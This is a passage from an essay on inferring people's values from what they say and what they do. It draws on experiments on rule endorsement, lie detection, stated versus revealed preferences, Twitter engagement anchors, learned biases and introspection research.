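Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They accounted for the correlation among each person's answers and tested whether people corrected themselves more often to fit a rule than to fit its opposite. The difference was clear for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity, and the other was that if you would pick coffee from a menu of coffee, tea and water, you should still pick coffee when water is unavailable. For some of the other rules there was little to compare. Subjects resolved 79 percent of their conflicts with one of these rules by changing their lottery choices, but its opposite produced only seven conflicts.

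Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on the menu rule with 451 people. On average, people who had adopted the rule and broken it corrected 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. This supports the original laboratory finding, though the effect was much smaller. However, 78 percent of participants adopted the rule and 51 percent adopted its opposite, so at least 29 percent must have adopted both, which is a reason to be careful with endorsements.

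People rarely correct their violations of the independence rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest that they may reject the rule, or that it may be too complicated for them to see that they have broken it. An observer trying to learn their values would want to respect their choices in the first case and help them in the second. The revision stage was supposed to separate mistakes from preferences, but an unrevised choice could be either.

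Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the rules look too good. Almost any rule seems sensible next to an absurd opposite, and participants saw nothing on the screen to suggest why they might want to break one. In their own experiment at the University of Bonn, Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd rules and called the others "choice assistants." They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they would have won by choosing differently. In one problem, the prize depended on a random number.

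| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery has a 20 percent chance of paying €30. The first has a 42 percent chance of paying €9 and the second only 38 percent, so stochastic dominance favors the first. But in the last column, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and can see that the second would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might sensibly take the second.

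Everyone in this experiment reviewed all their choices, whether or not they had broken a rule. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Their main analysis covered 237 people and four rules, or 948 cases. Most cases involved no violation, and another 16 percent or so were unclear. Of the 240 clear violations, about 167 were intentional and 73 were mistakes.

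One laboratory found mainly mistakes and another found mainly intentional violations. They used different lotteries, tested different people and counted different cases, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of how the experimenters asked. But the initial endorsements also varied widely. In Ohio, 82 percent of subjects initially endorsed *branch independence*, which makes nearly the same demand as Savage's principle, compared with 40 percent in Bonn. If second-order answers are to settle what people value, someone has to decide the right way to ask for them, and can't use the subjects' answers to decide that without asking another round of questions.

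Paying people to answer carefully doesn't remove the difficulty, because money gives them a reason to do so only if they want it and act on what they want. Someone who wanted to lose money but always pursued the opposite of their aims would give the same answers as someone who wanted to earn it and acted accordingly.

### A lie detector trained on facts

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong proposed training a lie detector on lies about facts before applying it to statements about values. Experimenters could label the training statements by checking the facts, rather than relying on people's opinions of each other. If Ruth says there are four eggs in the fridge, an experimenter can open the fridge. With enough recordings of true and false statements about eggs, the machine might learn what Ruth looks and sounds like when she lies.

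Nobody can check her claim to like the cake by opening the fridge, as they could with a claim about eggs. Armstrong finds this puzzling as well as inconvenient. If nobody can check a person's values even in principle, it is unclear why lying about them should cause grimaces and hesitations. He expects a lie about cake to set off the same responses as a lie about eggs, because people's own values feel like facts to them. He gives no data for this guess about psychology.

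The guess is also hard to test, because checking whether the machine works on values requires some value statements already known to be lies. An experimenter could have people rate paintings in private and then praise the ones they dislike, as in DePaulo and Bell's experiment, but that assumes the private ratings are honest. The machine might pass such a test, which would usefully show that its verdicts match what people say when they are alone.

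If the machine works less well on statements about values than on statements about facts, the difference could easily go unnoticed. Suppose it catches 90 percent of factual lies and wrongly flags 10 percent of factual truths, and is then used on 100 statements about values, 20 of which are lies. If it works equally well on values, it flags 18 lies and 8 truths. But values are harder to put into words than simple facts, and honest people may hesitate over them. Suppose the machine catches only half of the lies about values and flags 30 percent of the truths. It then flags 10 lies and 24 truths. An observer who trusted the original error rates would infer from these 34 flags that about 30 of the 100 statements were lies, and nothing in the recordings would reveal that most of the flagged speakers were telling the truth.

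### How often people lie, and how often anyone notices

The machine would not need to be very accurate to detect lies better than people do. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 47 percent of the lies and mistook 39 percent of the truths for lies. If one statement in five is a lie, a listener with those error rates is right only 23 percent of the time when calling a statement a lie. Such unreliable judgments strengthen Armstrong's case against a database of human labels.

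Bond and DePaulo's 54 percent figure also weakens a premise of Armstrong's proposal. He starts from watching someone claim values they plainly lack and seeing the lie in their face. If faces were that easy to read, listeners should be able to tell lies from truths more than 54 percent of the time. Perhaps a machine could learn to read signs that people miss, since the figure is for unaided people. Or perhaps the signs are faint, and the observer in Armstrong's example interprets the grimace using what they already know about the speaker's behavior.

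People may also lie less often than the worry about dishonesty suggests. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which people observed something such as the roll of a die and received more money for reporting some results than others. Nobody else saw the result, so they could lie safely. On average, they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

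Experimenters can measure how often people lie about a private die roll without identifying the liars, because they know how often a die lands on six. If 600 people each roll a die and get paid only for reporting a six, about 100 of them will roll one. If 225 report a six, then about 125 of the other 500 lied, which is a quarter of those who had anything to gain by lying. Experimenters can't do the same calculation when 570 out of 600 people say that they value honesty, because nobody knows what share of people actually do.

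In experiments where people could earn more by lying about a die roll, many told the truth. This makes it more reasonable to presume that people tell the truth, but how far that presumption extends to statements about their values depends on why they were honest. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. In the dice experiments, the second motive discourages lying because reporting a six looks suspicious. But when people are asked about their values, the same motive gives even a dishonest person a reason to say "I value honesty."

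### People who believe what they say

A perfect lie detector would still miss false statements that the speaker believes. The commenter who raised this objection to Armstrong's proposal was thinking of people who consider themselves kind or fond of animals and don't notice how often they act otherwise. Suppose 100 people say they value animals, and 60 are right, 10 are lying and 30 are sincerely mistaken. Removing the 10 lies leaves 60 true statements out of 90, which raises accuracy from 60 percent to 67 percent. If most false claims about values are sincere, as the commenter believed, a better detector can't help much.

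Armstrong says that people use their models of their own values to define those values, which gives him a possible reply. On that view, the 30 are right that they value animals, because they think they do, and their behavior falls short of that value. The detector would then be detecting the right thing, but only because the observer had decided to give a person's self-image priority over everything else about them. The commenter evidently gives more weight to what people do.

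Another commenter thought that "I value animals" was nearly worthless, whether or not the speaker was lying, and that "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative. The second statement is no easier to verify by watching the speaker's face, but it includes something the speaker would give up, so an observer could at least look at what the speaker does when the two conflict.

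## Checking words against deeds

If Ruth says that she values animals more than economic growth, an observer can check this against how she votes and what she buys. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests building this kind of check into value learning. Shah proposes assuming that what we infer from people's speech should mostly agree with what we infer from their actions, and adding rules for the cases where it doesn't. In 2018 he knew of no research on resolving such conflicts, though he was optimistic about it. He pointed to one proposal that suggested some rules, but its author hadn't tried them on real problems.

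The agreement assumption does not by itself establish what a person values. If Ruth drinks coffee and says she prefers coffee, anyone can see that her words and deeds agree. But they would also agree if she preferred water and reversed her preference in both. Agreement is a fact about her policy. The normative assumption is that when her words and deeds agree, they show what she values. This excludes some strange people, such as the Ruth who wanted the phone and went after the sword only for the pleasure of praising it. If she drinks coffee and says "water," the observer still has to decide whether to believe her words or her deeds.

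### Adding up the evidence

Jeon and colleagues extend their formula for a single utterance to any number of signals from the same person. Suppose a robot has observed $n$ signals, $c_1$ to $c_n$, some of them words and some of them actions. The probability of the whole set, given the person's reward function $r$, is

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\,r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c\in C_i}\exp\big(\beta_i\,r(\psi_i(c))\big)}.$$

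Each signal has its own choice set, grounding function and β, so the robot can treat Ruth's drinks as better evidence than her remarks, or the other way round. The formula holds only if the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. This means that someone who already knew exactly what Ruth valued would learn nothing about her next drink from her next remark.

How much an observer learns when words and deeds agree depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to prefer coffee or water, and her words and deeds each indicate the right drink 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, both are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time, so when they agree, the observer can be 94 percent sure of her preference (0.64 out of 0.68). But if her deeds are wrong exactly when her words are, the two always agree, and the observer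 can be only 80 percent sure. If the errors are shared on half of all occasions and independent on the rest, agreement lets the observer be 86 percent sure.

Shared errors are what we should expect if the same planner produces both signals. Write $w$ for her words and $d$ for her deeds. An observer who doesn't know her planner has to average over the possibilities:

$$P(w,d\mid R)=\sum_p P(p)\,P(w\mid R,p)\,P(d\mid R,p).$$

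In general, the joint probability $P(w,d\mid R)$ is not the product of $P(w\mid R)$ and $P(d\mid R)$, even if words and deeds are independent under every planner. Suppose the observer gives an 80 percent chance that Ruth picks and names the drink she likes, and a 20 percent chance that she reverses both. After a hundred cups of coffee and a hundred remarks in its favor, the observer is still only 80 percent sure that she likes it. In a more ordinary case, all of Ruth's colleagues drink coffee, and she may both order it and praise it because she wants to fit in.

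So far we have assumed that the observer knows how reliable each signal is. Without that knowledge, reports that are 80 percent reliable from someone who prefers coffee look exactly like reports that are 20 percent reliable from someone who prefers water. Comparing more signals helps somewhat. Let $q$ be the chance that a signal is right, whichever answer is true, and let $a=2q-1$, which is 1 for a perfect signal, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a signal that is always wrong. If two signals have independent errors, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their $a$'s.

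Suppose that over many questions Ruth's words match her deeds 68 percent of the time, and a friend's guesses about her match each of them 62 percent of the time. The three differences are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, so

$$a_{\text{words}}^2=\frac{0.36\times0.24}{0.24}=0.36,$$

and $a_{\text{words}}$ is either 0.6 or −0.6. Ruth's words are 80 percent reliable or 20 percent reliable. Her deeds are too, and the friend is right either 70 or 30 percent of the time. All three signals must be better than chance or all three worse. The agreement rates measure how much the signals reveal but leave open which way they point, which is the mirror image again. Even this much requires independence, and a friend who bases her guesses on what Ruth says and does won't provide it.

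*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) has a more encouraging result for an observer who already knows how each kind of evidence depends on the reward function. If Ruth's drinks can distinguish two reward functions that her remarks can't, and her remarks can distinguish another two that her drinks can't, the two sources together leave less ambiguity than either does alone. But according to the paper, most sources seem to have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so adding a second one may help less than expected.

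### Trips people took and trips they imagined

Transport researchers began combining words and deeds well before roboticists did. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa's *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990) fitted one model to commuters' actual choices and their stated intentions. It concluded that stated intentions are useful for prediction if researchers properly correct the biases and errors in them.

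Models of this kind assume that a traveler has the same taste weights in both sources. A taste weight is how much an extra hour, say, or an extra thousand yen counts against a trip. If $w$ now stands for the list of weights and $\Delta x$ for the differences between two options, the log-odds of choosing one over the other are

$$w\cdot\Delta x\ \text{ for actual trips}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu\,w\cdot\Delta x\ \text{ for survey answers}.$$

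The scale μ is below 1 if the survey answers are noisier than the trips and above 1 if they are less noisy. *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (Bradley and Daly, 1994) describes the method as allowing for different amounts of unexplained variation in different types of data.

Suppose that in people's actual trips an hour has a weight of −0.6 and a thousand yen a weight of −0.4, and that the survey gives −0.3 and −0.2. An hour is worth 1,500 yen in both, so the tastes match and the survey is just noisier, with μ at 0.5. If the survey had given −0.1 and −0.2, an hour would have been worth 500 yen, and no value of μ could have made the two sets of weights match. A test needs at least two weights in common, because with only one, a suitable μ could explain any difference in size.

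Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out the usual test in 1993. The researcher fits a model to each of the two sources separately, then fits both together with common weights, and checks how much worse the joint fit is. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada give enough figures in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* to carry out this test, though they don't report it. They surveyed people traveling by train, bus and car between two districts, recorded how each person had traveled, and asked bus and car passengers which option they would choose if, for instance, the railway ran more trains with high-grade rail cars.

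| | Actual trips | Survey answers | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of choices | 255 | 434 | 689 |
| Value of an hour on a business trip | ¥1,500 | ¥400 | ¥560 |
| Free parameters | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Log-likelihood | −149.25 | −271.18 | −427.59 |

The separate log-likelihoods add up to −420.43, which is 7.16 better than the pooled fit. The test statistic is twice that difference, or 14.3. The separate models have three more free parameters than the pooled one, so a statistic above 7.8 rejects matching weights at the usual 5 percent level. So these travelers' words and deeds seem to reflect different tastes, even after allowing for noise. The calculation probably overstates the evidence, because it treats all 434 survey answers as independent when they came from at most 114 people. The estimated μ was 1.33, which would make the answers slightly less noisy than the trips, but the difference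 from 1 could easily be chance.

Morikawa and colleagues did allow some disagreement. People's general liking for trains and buses differed between the two sources, so the model estimated it separately for each. The forecasts used the figures from actual trips because the aim was to predict behavior. This is the kind of rule for handling conflict that Shah wanted, and it favors deeds. That makes sense for a railway forecasting ticket sales. But if Ruth drives everywhere and wishes she took the train, a helper would need some other reason to favor the car.

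Such comparisons can also show closer agreement between what people say and what they do. *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams, 1992) compared survey answers with 730 actual trips to rivers and lakes in southwestern Alberta. In the survey, 413 people each made 16 choices among an imaginary site with running water, another with standing water, and visiting neither. The two sources seemed to show different preferences when estimated separately, but the preferences looked similar once the model also estimated the sources' relative scale.

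Azevedo, Herriges and Kling (2000), in *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?*, again found disagreement, in a study of trips to wetlands in Iowa. They asked residents how many trips they had taken and how many they would have taken if each trip had cost a certain amount more. Their tests consistently rejected the hypothesis that both sets of answers came from the same preferences. The paper describes how three schools of economists would read this result. "RP-lovers," who trust revealed preferences, would blame the hypothetical questions. "SP-lovers" would blame the actual-trip data, since researchers have to guess what a trip costs each visitor, including the value of their time. "Agnostics" would expect the sources to differ and would use each to correct the other. All three schools accept the result, so it can't settle which of them is right.

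An earlier survey that Azevedo and colleagues cite covered 616 comparisons between stated and revealed values for essentially the same good. The ratio of stated to revealed value ranged from 0.005 to 10.269 but was generally near 1, and the two were highly correlated. This is decent evidence that people's answers are related to their behavior, but weaker evidence about their values, for two reasons. First, reversing all the weights in both sources leaves the fit unchanged, so these tests can't rule out the reversed weights. Second, much of the evidence about deeds in these studies is also speech. For example, the researchers asked the Iowans to recall their wetland trips instead of observing them.

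Robotics now links sources in a similar way. In a 2026 system for people and robots that cook together, one set of preferences shapes both what the person does and what the robot should do. The robot learns those preferences from both the person's moves in the kitchen and her deliberate feedback, and combining the two helped in simulations. The method assumes that the person and the robot keep fixed roles and that the person's moves reveal what she wants. If Ruth leaves the onions in large pieces because she is tired, a robot relying on her moves might infer that she likes them that way.

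### When Alice says toast and eats cake

Shah later worked on the conflicts that he had found nobody studying. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to cake in weak moments. A program that learns from language would be confident that she wants toast, and one that learns from choices would be confident that she wants cake, so at least one of them would have a bad model of her.

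Multiplying the probabilities, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula, can go badly wrong here. Suppose Alice's favorite is toast, cake or pasta, each equally likely at first, and the two programs assign these probabilities to what they observed:

| Alice's favorite | Probability of her words | Probability of her meals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
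| Pasta | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Combining the two programs' results gives 85 percent confidence that Alice's favorite is pasta, although she neither asks for it nor eats it. Pasta wins because neither program gives it a probability near zero. A better model of Alice would avoid this, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone will build a perfect one, so they look for a method that becomes less certain when its sources conflict.

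How uncertain the program should be depends on what it does next. In another of their examples, an assistant books a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Her words suggest the $9 flight, and her record suggests the $1 flight. But she may weigh time and money more evenly than either source suggests, in which case one of the middle flights would suit her best. The assistant should treat all four flights as possible choices and ask her.

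Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design*, starts with one reward function from each source. It simulates an agent that pursues the first some of the time and the second the rest of the time, then looks for a single reward function that would explain the mixed behavior. Repeating this with different mixtures gives a range of candidates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any of them brings Alice at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two sources would. This guarantee is useful when one source is roughly right, but very weak when both are badly wrong.

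Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen where flour can become dough, and dough can become either cake or toast. When one source favors cake and the other toast, the best plan is to make the dough, which both need, and then wait for more information. Their method did this more reliably than the simpler alternatives, though it sometimes did nothing. But making dough uses up the flour, which rules out pasta. In a further test, both sources gave pasta a small reward, so pasta would be the right choice if each had exaggerated its own favorite. A more cautious version of the method saved the flour, but it makes less use of what the sources agree on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, since a program that relies on points of agreement has less protection when both sources make the same mistake.

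None of these tests involved anyone speaking. The researchers wrote most of the reward functions by hand, and inferred one from a cake that was already in the kitchen. The method also treats its two sources equally by default, which is already a choice about how to resolve conflicts between them. An observer with a reason to trust Alice's meals more than her words would have to add that to the method.

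### One signal with an assumed meaning

An observer could instead assume the meaning of a single signal and use it to interpret all the others. A signal used in this way is an *anchor*. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter, where people clicked, replied and lingered for all sorts of reasons, including anger. Users could also press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet. If $V=1$ means that a user values the notification, the anchor assumption is

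$$P(V=1\mid \text{See less often}=1)=0.$$

In words, nobody presses that button on something they value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an assumption about one button can let us infer from a reply whether the user valued the notification. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and users value half of them. They press "See less often" on 100 and reply to 2 of those 100. The anchor assumption is that people press the button only on notifications they don't value, so all 100 are unvalued. If unvalued notifications get replies at the same rate whether or not anyone presses the button, then 2 percent of the 500 unvalued notifications, or 10, got a reply. If there were 60 replies altogether, the other 50 went to valued notifications, so a reply is 83 percent likely to mean that the user valued the notification. With the opposite anchor, that people press the button only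 on notifications they value, the same data would give 17 percent.

The calculation can also give impossible results when the independence condition fails. Suppose users had clicked on 90 of the 100 notifications they wanted to see less of. The same reasoning implies that they clicked on 450 of the 500 unvalued ones. But if there were only 400 clicks in total, they must have clicked on −50 of the notifications they valued. When Milli and colleagues modeled real data by treating all behaviors as independent given value, they got negative estimates for most of the probabilities and set those to zero. People often open a notification to find out whether they want it, so opening one makes pressing "See less often" more likely. The estimates became sensible only after the model included that link.

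| If the user did this, the probability that they valued the notification | All behaviors independent | Button not linked to clicking and opening | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Besides the anchor, the full model assumes that pressing the button always depends partly on value and doesn't affect the other behaviors. It also assumes that once someone has pressed it, whether they had opened the notification gives no further information about its value. Milli and colleagues set the overall share of valued notifications at one half. To estimate how clicking and opening relate to value, they compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by Twitter's algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.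 They describe this last step as a rough heuristic to use with care. It relies on the algorithm being fairly good at finding what people value, which a critic of Twitter might well dispute.

The results look plausible, with replies counting for more than clicks. But their plausibility is only modest support, because Milli and colleagues had expected an order like this and revised the model when most behaviors seemed to count as evidence against value. They suggest comparing the estimates with what users say in surveys about the content they value. That would be worth doing, though it would again raise the question of when to believe what people say.

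The choice of anchor matters a great deal. Milli and colleagues warn against using Twitter's "Favorite" button, because people also pressed it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. People are less likely to press "See less often" out of politeness, but a user who finds football news fascinating might still press it during exam week to avoid distraction. If many people use the button that way, the model's inferences from everything else they do will be wrong.

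### Learning someone's mistakes where the goal is known

The observer may instead know what a person wants in a few situations. By watching her in those situations, the observer could learn what mistakes she makes and correct for them elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people who moved around small mazes containing good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly. Others had a bias, such as giving in to a nearby temptation, looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the chance of slipping. Each type also had a version that chose somewhat at random.

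A neural network served as the planner. The researchers first trained it on 7,000 examples of behavior paired with the true rewards, so that it learned how the simulated person turned rewards into moves. They then froze it and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more mazes from behavior alone. They scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

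| What the observer assumes | Share of the possible reward, on average |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The person is close to perfect, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| The rewards are known in 7,000 mazes | 89.5% |
| Nothing about the rewards or how well the person plans | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. With no assumption constraining the planner, the network found rewards that were useless as a guide to what the simulated person wanted. Yet it predicted behavior better than any of the other methods. When the person planned perfectly, it predicted 72 percent of moves in altered mazes, against 62 percent for the method that had learned from known rewards. An observer who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have chosen the one that revealed least about what the person wanted.

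The other rows are encouraging, with some reservations. Learning biases loses much of its advantage if the observer can use an exact planner instead of a neural network. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact model of their planning recovered 98 percent of the reward, compared with 87 percent for the network trained on known rewards. Knowing some rewards was only slightly better than assuming that people are close to rational, which doesn't require knowing any rewards.

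In real life, somebody has to supply the known rewards. In a podcast interview with Shah about the paper, Daniel Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If they would rather have a ticket than nothing, and they maximize expected utility, two tickets are worth twice as much to them as one. This gives a precise scale, but it assumes that people want the tickets, so it is another anchor.

The method also assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define this formally. A rule such as "plan well in this maze and badly in that one" still counts as a single planner, so the assumption excludes it only if we also prefer simple planners, which neural networks tend to learn. The paper calls the assumption strong because people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks. The experiment couldn't test how much this matters,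 since each simulated person had the same bias in every maze.

Suppose Ruth plays games for money. An observer assumes that she wants to win and finds that she picks the better-paying option 80 percent of the time. The observer then sees her choose coffee over water on 80 percent of mornings and concludes that she prefers coffee. But perhaps Ruth chooses carefully when money is at stake and by habit at breakfast, where she picks the drink she likes less 80 percent of the time. In that case she prefers water. The observer can't tell which is true by watching more games, and measuring her bias at breakfast directly would require already knowing which drink she prefers.

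An observer could calibrate her speech in the same way, by asking which of two cash prizes she wants and checking that she names the larger. She would probably get nearly every answer right, since she only has to compare two numbers. Whether she can report as accurately on why she reaches for the coffee depends on what she consults when asked.

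## Whether reports draw on the same inner values as choices

Ruth could answer a question about coffee by consulting whatever makes her choose it. She could also consult something else, such as a general idea of why people drink coffee or a memory of what she said last time. Most listeners assume, without noticing, that her report comes from the same inner state that drives her choices. They also take that state to be what she values.

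The assumption that Ruth's reports and choices draw on the same values has two parts. The first is that one state produces both her words and her choices, a claim about how her mind works that experiments can help test. The second is that this state is a value. The first could be true and the second false, since a craving might produce both Ruth's coffee drinking and her talk about coffee while she wished she were rid of the craving.

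Both parts go beyond Ruth's policy. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, two planners count as the same if they always turn the same reward function into the same behavior, however differently they work inside. An observer who could see how Ruth produces her behavior would therefore have evidence that the theorem doesn't directly cover. (Treating speech and action as separate systems didn't help earlier, because the observer still saw only what came out of them.)

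### Two programs for a poker player

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has to call his bet or fold. Counting the cards they share, she has three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. His hand could be any of the 990 possible pairs from the 45 cards Alice can't see, so going by the cards alone, she is almost certain to win. But Bob has been playing very confidently.

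Suppose Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. If she wants money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants Bob, she has judged from his confidence that he holds the tens, and she hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. The two reward functions are exact opposites on this hand, and Alice acts rationally under both. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each.

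| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behavior |
| Calls if that chance is | Above 50 percent | Below 50 percent |

Her call doesn't reveal which program she is running, but anyone who could read the program would know.

Watching another hand could also distinguish these two. If Bob played nervously, the money program would still call and the love program would fold. A harder case is an Alice who wants to lose money but always picks the action that serves that aim worst. She would play every hand exactly as the money-seeking Alice does. Someone reading her program might find the aim of losing stored in it, followed by an instruction to choose against that aim, but no one could learn this from watching her play.

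Armstrong and Mindermann concede that reading the program helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest. For example, a program might give each action a number and pick the action with the lowest one. It always picks the worst available action if the numbers are rewards, and the best if they are penalties. The instructions are identical in both cases, so someone has to say what the numbers stand for. Programmers usually do this by choosing helpful names, but the parts of a brain have no such labels.

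We can also give Alice a line of code for answering questions. A friend asks why she called, and she says "for the money." In one version of her program, this line looks up the stored aim that decides her calls. In another, it produces "for the money" whatever the stored aim is. To find out which version she has, we could change the stored aim from money to love. Her play would change in both versions, but her answer would change only in the first. Psychologists can't do this to a person, so they have mostly looked for things that influence people's choices and checked whether people mention them.

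### Explaining a choice after making it

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiments of this kind. In one, 52 passersby judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

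Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by reporting what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by looking inward. Another of their studies supports this more directly. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers. Yet 86 percent of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Those who read the description seem to have learned nothing about its effect that they couldn't have guessed without reading it.

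These experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. An influence that shows up in a group also need not explain any particular person's choice. In one study, memorizing word pairs such as "ocean–moon" raised the share of students who later gave a related answer, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10 to 20 percent on average. About half of the students who gave such answers would therefore have given them anyway. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may well have been right about the reason.

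Even if people could introspect perfectly, an observer would still have to separate a person's values from her planner, because an accurate account of what drove a choice describes both. A perfectly introspective shopper would have said that she chose the stockings because they were on the right, and nobody would infer from this that she valued their being on the right.

"I prefer coffee" reports a preference, while "I drink it for the taste" gives a reason for a choice. Nisbett and Wilson doubted reports of the second kind, but granted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) revisits their stocking study and argues that skeptical readings of it have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

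But some of the older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed cast doubt on reports of feelings too. In one, people afraid of snakes heard what they took to be their own heartbeat, which never sped up when a picture of a snake appeared. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were just noise, but they didn't say they were less afraid. Perhaps their fear had shrunk and their reports were wrong. Or perhaps their reports were right, and the heartbeats had made them bolder without making them less afraid. Both explanations fit what they said and how close they went.

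The shoppers could at least see which stockings they had picked, but in 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people who were wrong even about what they had chosen. They asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some rounds they used sleight of hand to substitute the rejected face. People missed most of the swaps and explained choices they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. In a 2006 follow-up, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, they complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but that nobody had built a research program on it.

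A reason that cites a feature found only in the rejected face can't accurately describe what drove the choice, but it could still say something true about the person. Someone who says "I like her earrings" may really like earrings and have picked the other face for its smile. The swaps therefore give more reason to doubt "I chose her because of the earrings" than to doubt "I like earrings." They also don't show how much people cared which face they got. If the two seemed about equally attractive, people may have had little preference to report.

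### When people have something to remember

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) tried to explain why some reports are accurate and others aren't. On their account, people can report what they were attending to at the time, especially if they think aloud or answer immediately afterwards. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer the answer. The shoppers presumably paid no attention to position, so they had nothing to remember.

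The evidence they collected is much more favorable to self-reports. In one card-sorting experiment, people said where they would put each card and then did so on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. An earlier version had seemed to show words and deeds coming apart, because people sorted 72 percent of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule on only 48 percent of trials. But there were only two piles, so a person who didn't know the answer would still be right half the time. If people know the answer on a share $k$ of trials, the share they sort correctly is

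$$k+\tfrac12(1-k).$$

Setting this to 72 percent gives a $k$ of 44 percent, close to the share of trials on which they stated a correct rule.

These people were reporting simple rules they had in mind at the time. Ericsson and Simon expected reports to become less complete as practice makes a process automatic, and they thought that people may have no direct access to their motives for many activities. If so, Ruth could say a lot about a drink she had deliberated over, but little about the coffee she reaches for every morning. Her reports would be least reliable about her habits, where a helper would most like to know whether she wants what she does.

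They also gave verbal reports no special authority. They thought a psychologist should treat words like reaction times, as data to explain with a model of how the speaker produced them. For example, if someone says yes when asked whether she broke a problem into smaller steps, she may just be agreeing. If she describes particular steps that fit the way she solved it, she probably remembers them. This check is harder to apply to values, because there is nothing like a solution to compare with Ruth's detailed account of her love of honesty.

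### Stated weights and fitted weights

Recent experiments compare people's accounts of many choices with a statistical model of those choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), each person in three groups of roughly 240 chose between two options 100 times. Two groups chose between homes to rent and the third between movies. Every option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much each attribute had mattered and in which direction.

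Morris and colleagues then estimated the weights from the choices, much as transport researchers estimate taste weights from trips. The standard model assumes that people weigh all the attributes. Because people often simplify, the researchers also fitted versions in which a person uses a single attribute, treats several attributes as equally important, or notes only which option is better on each attribute.

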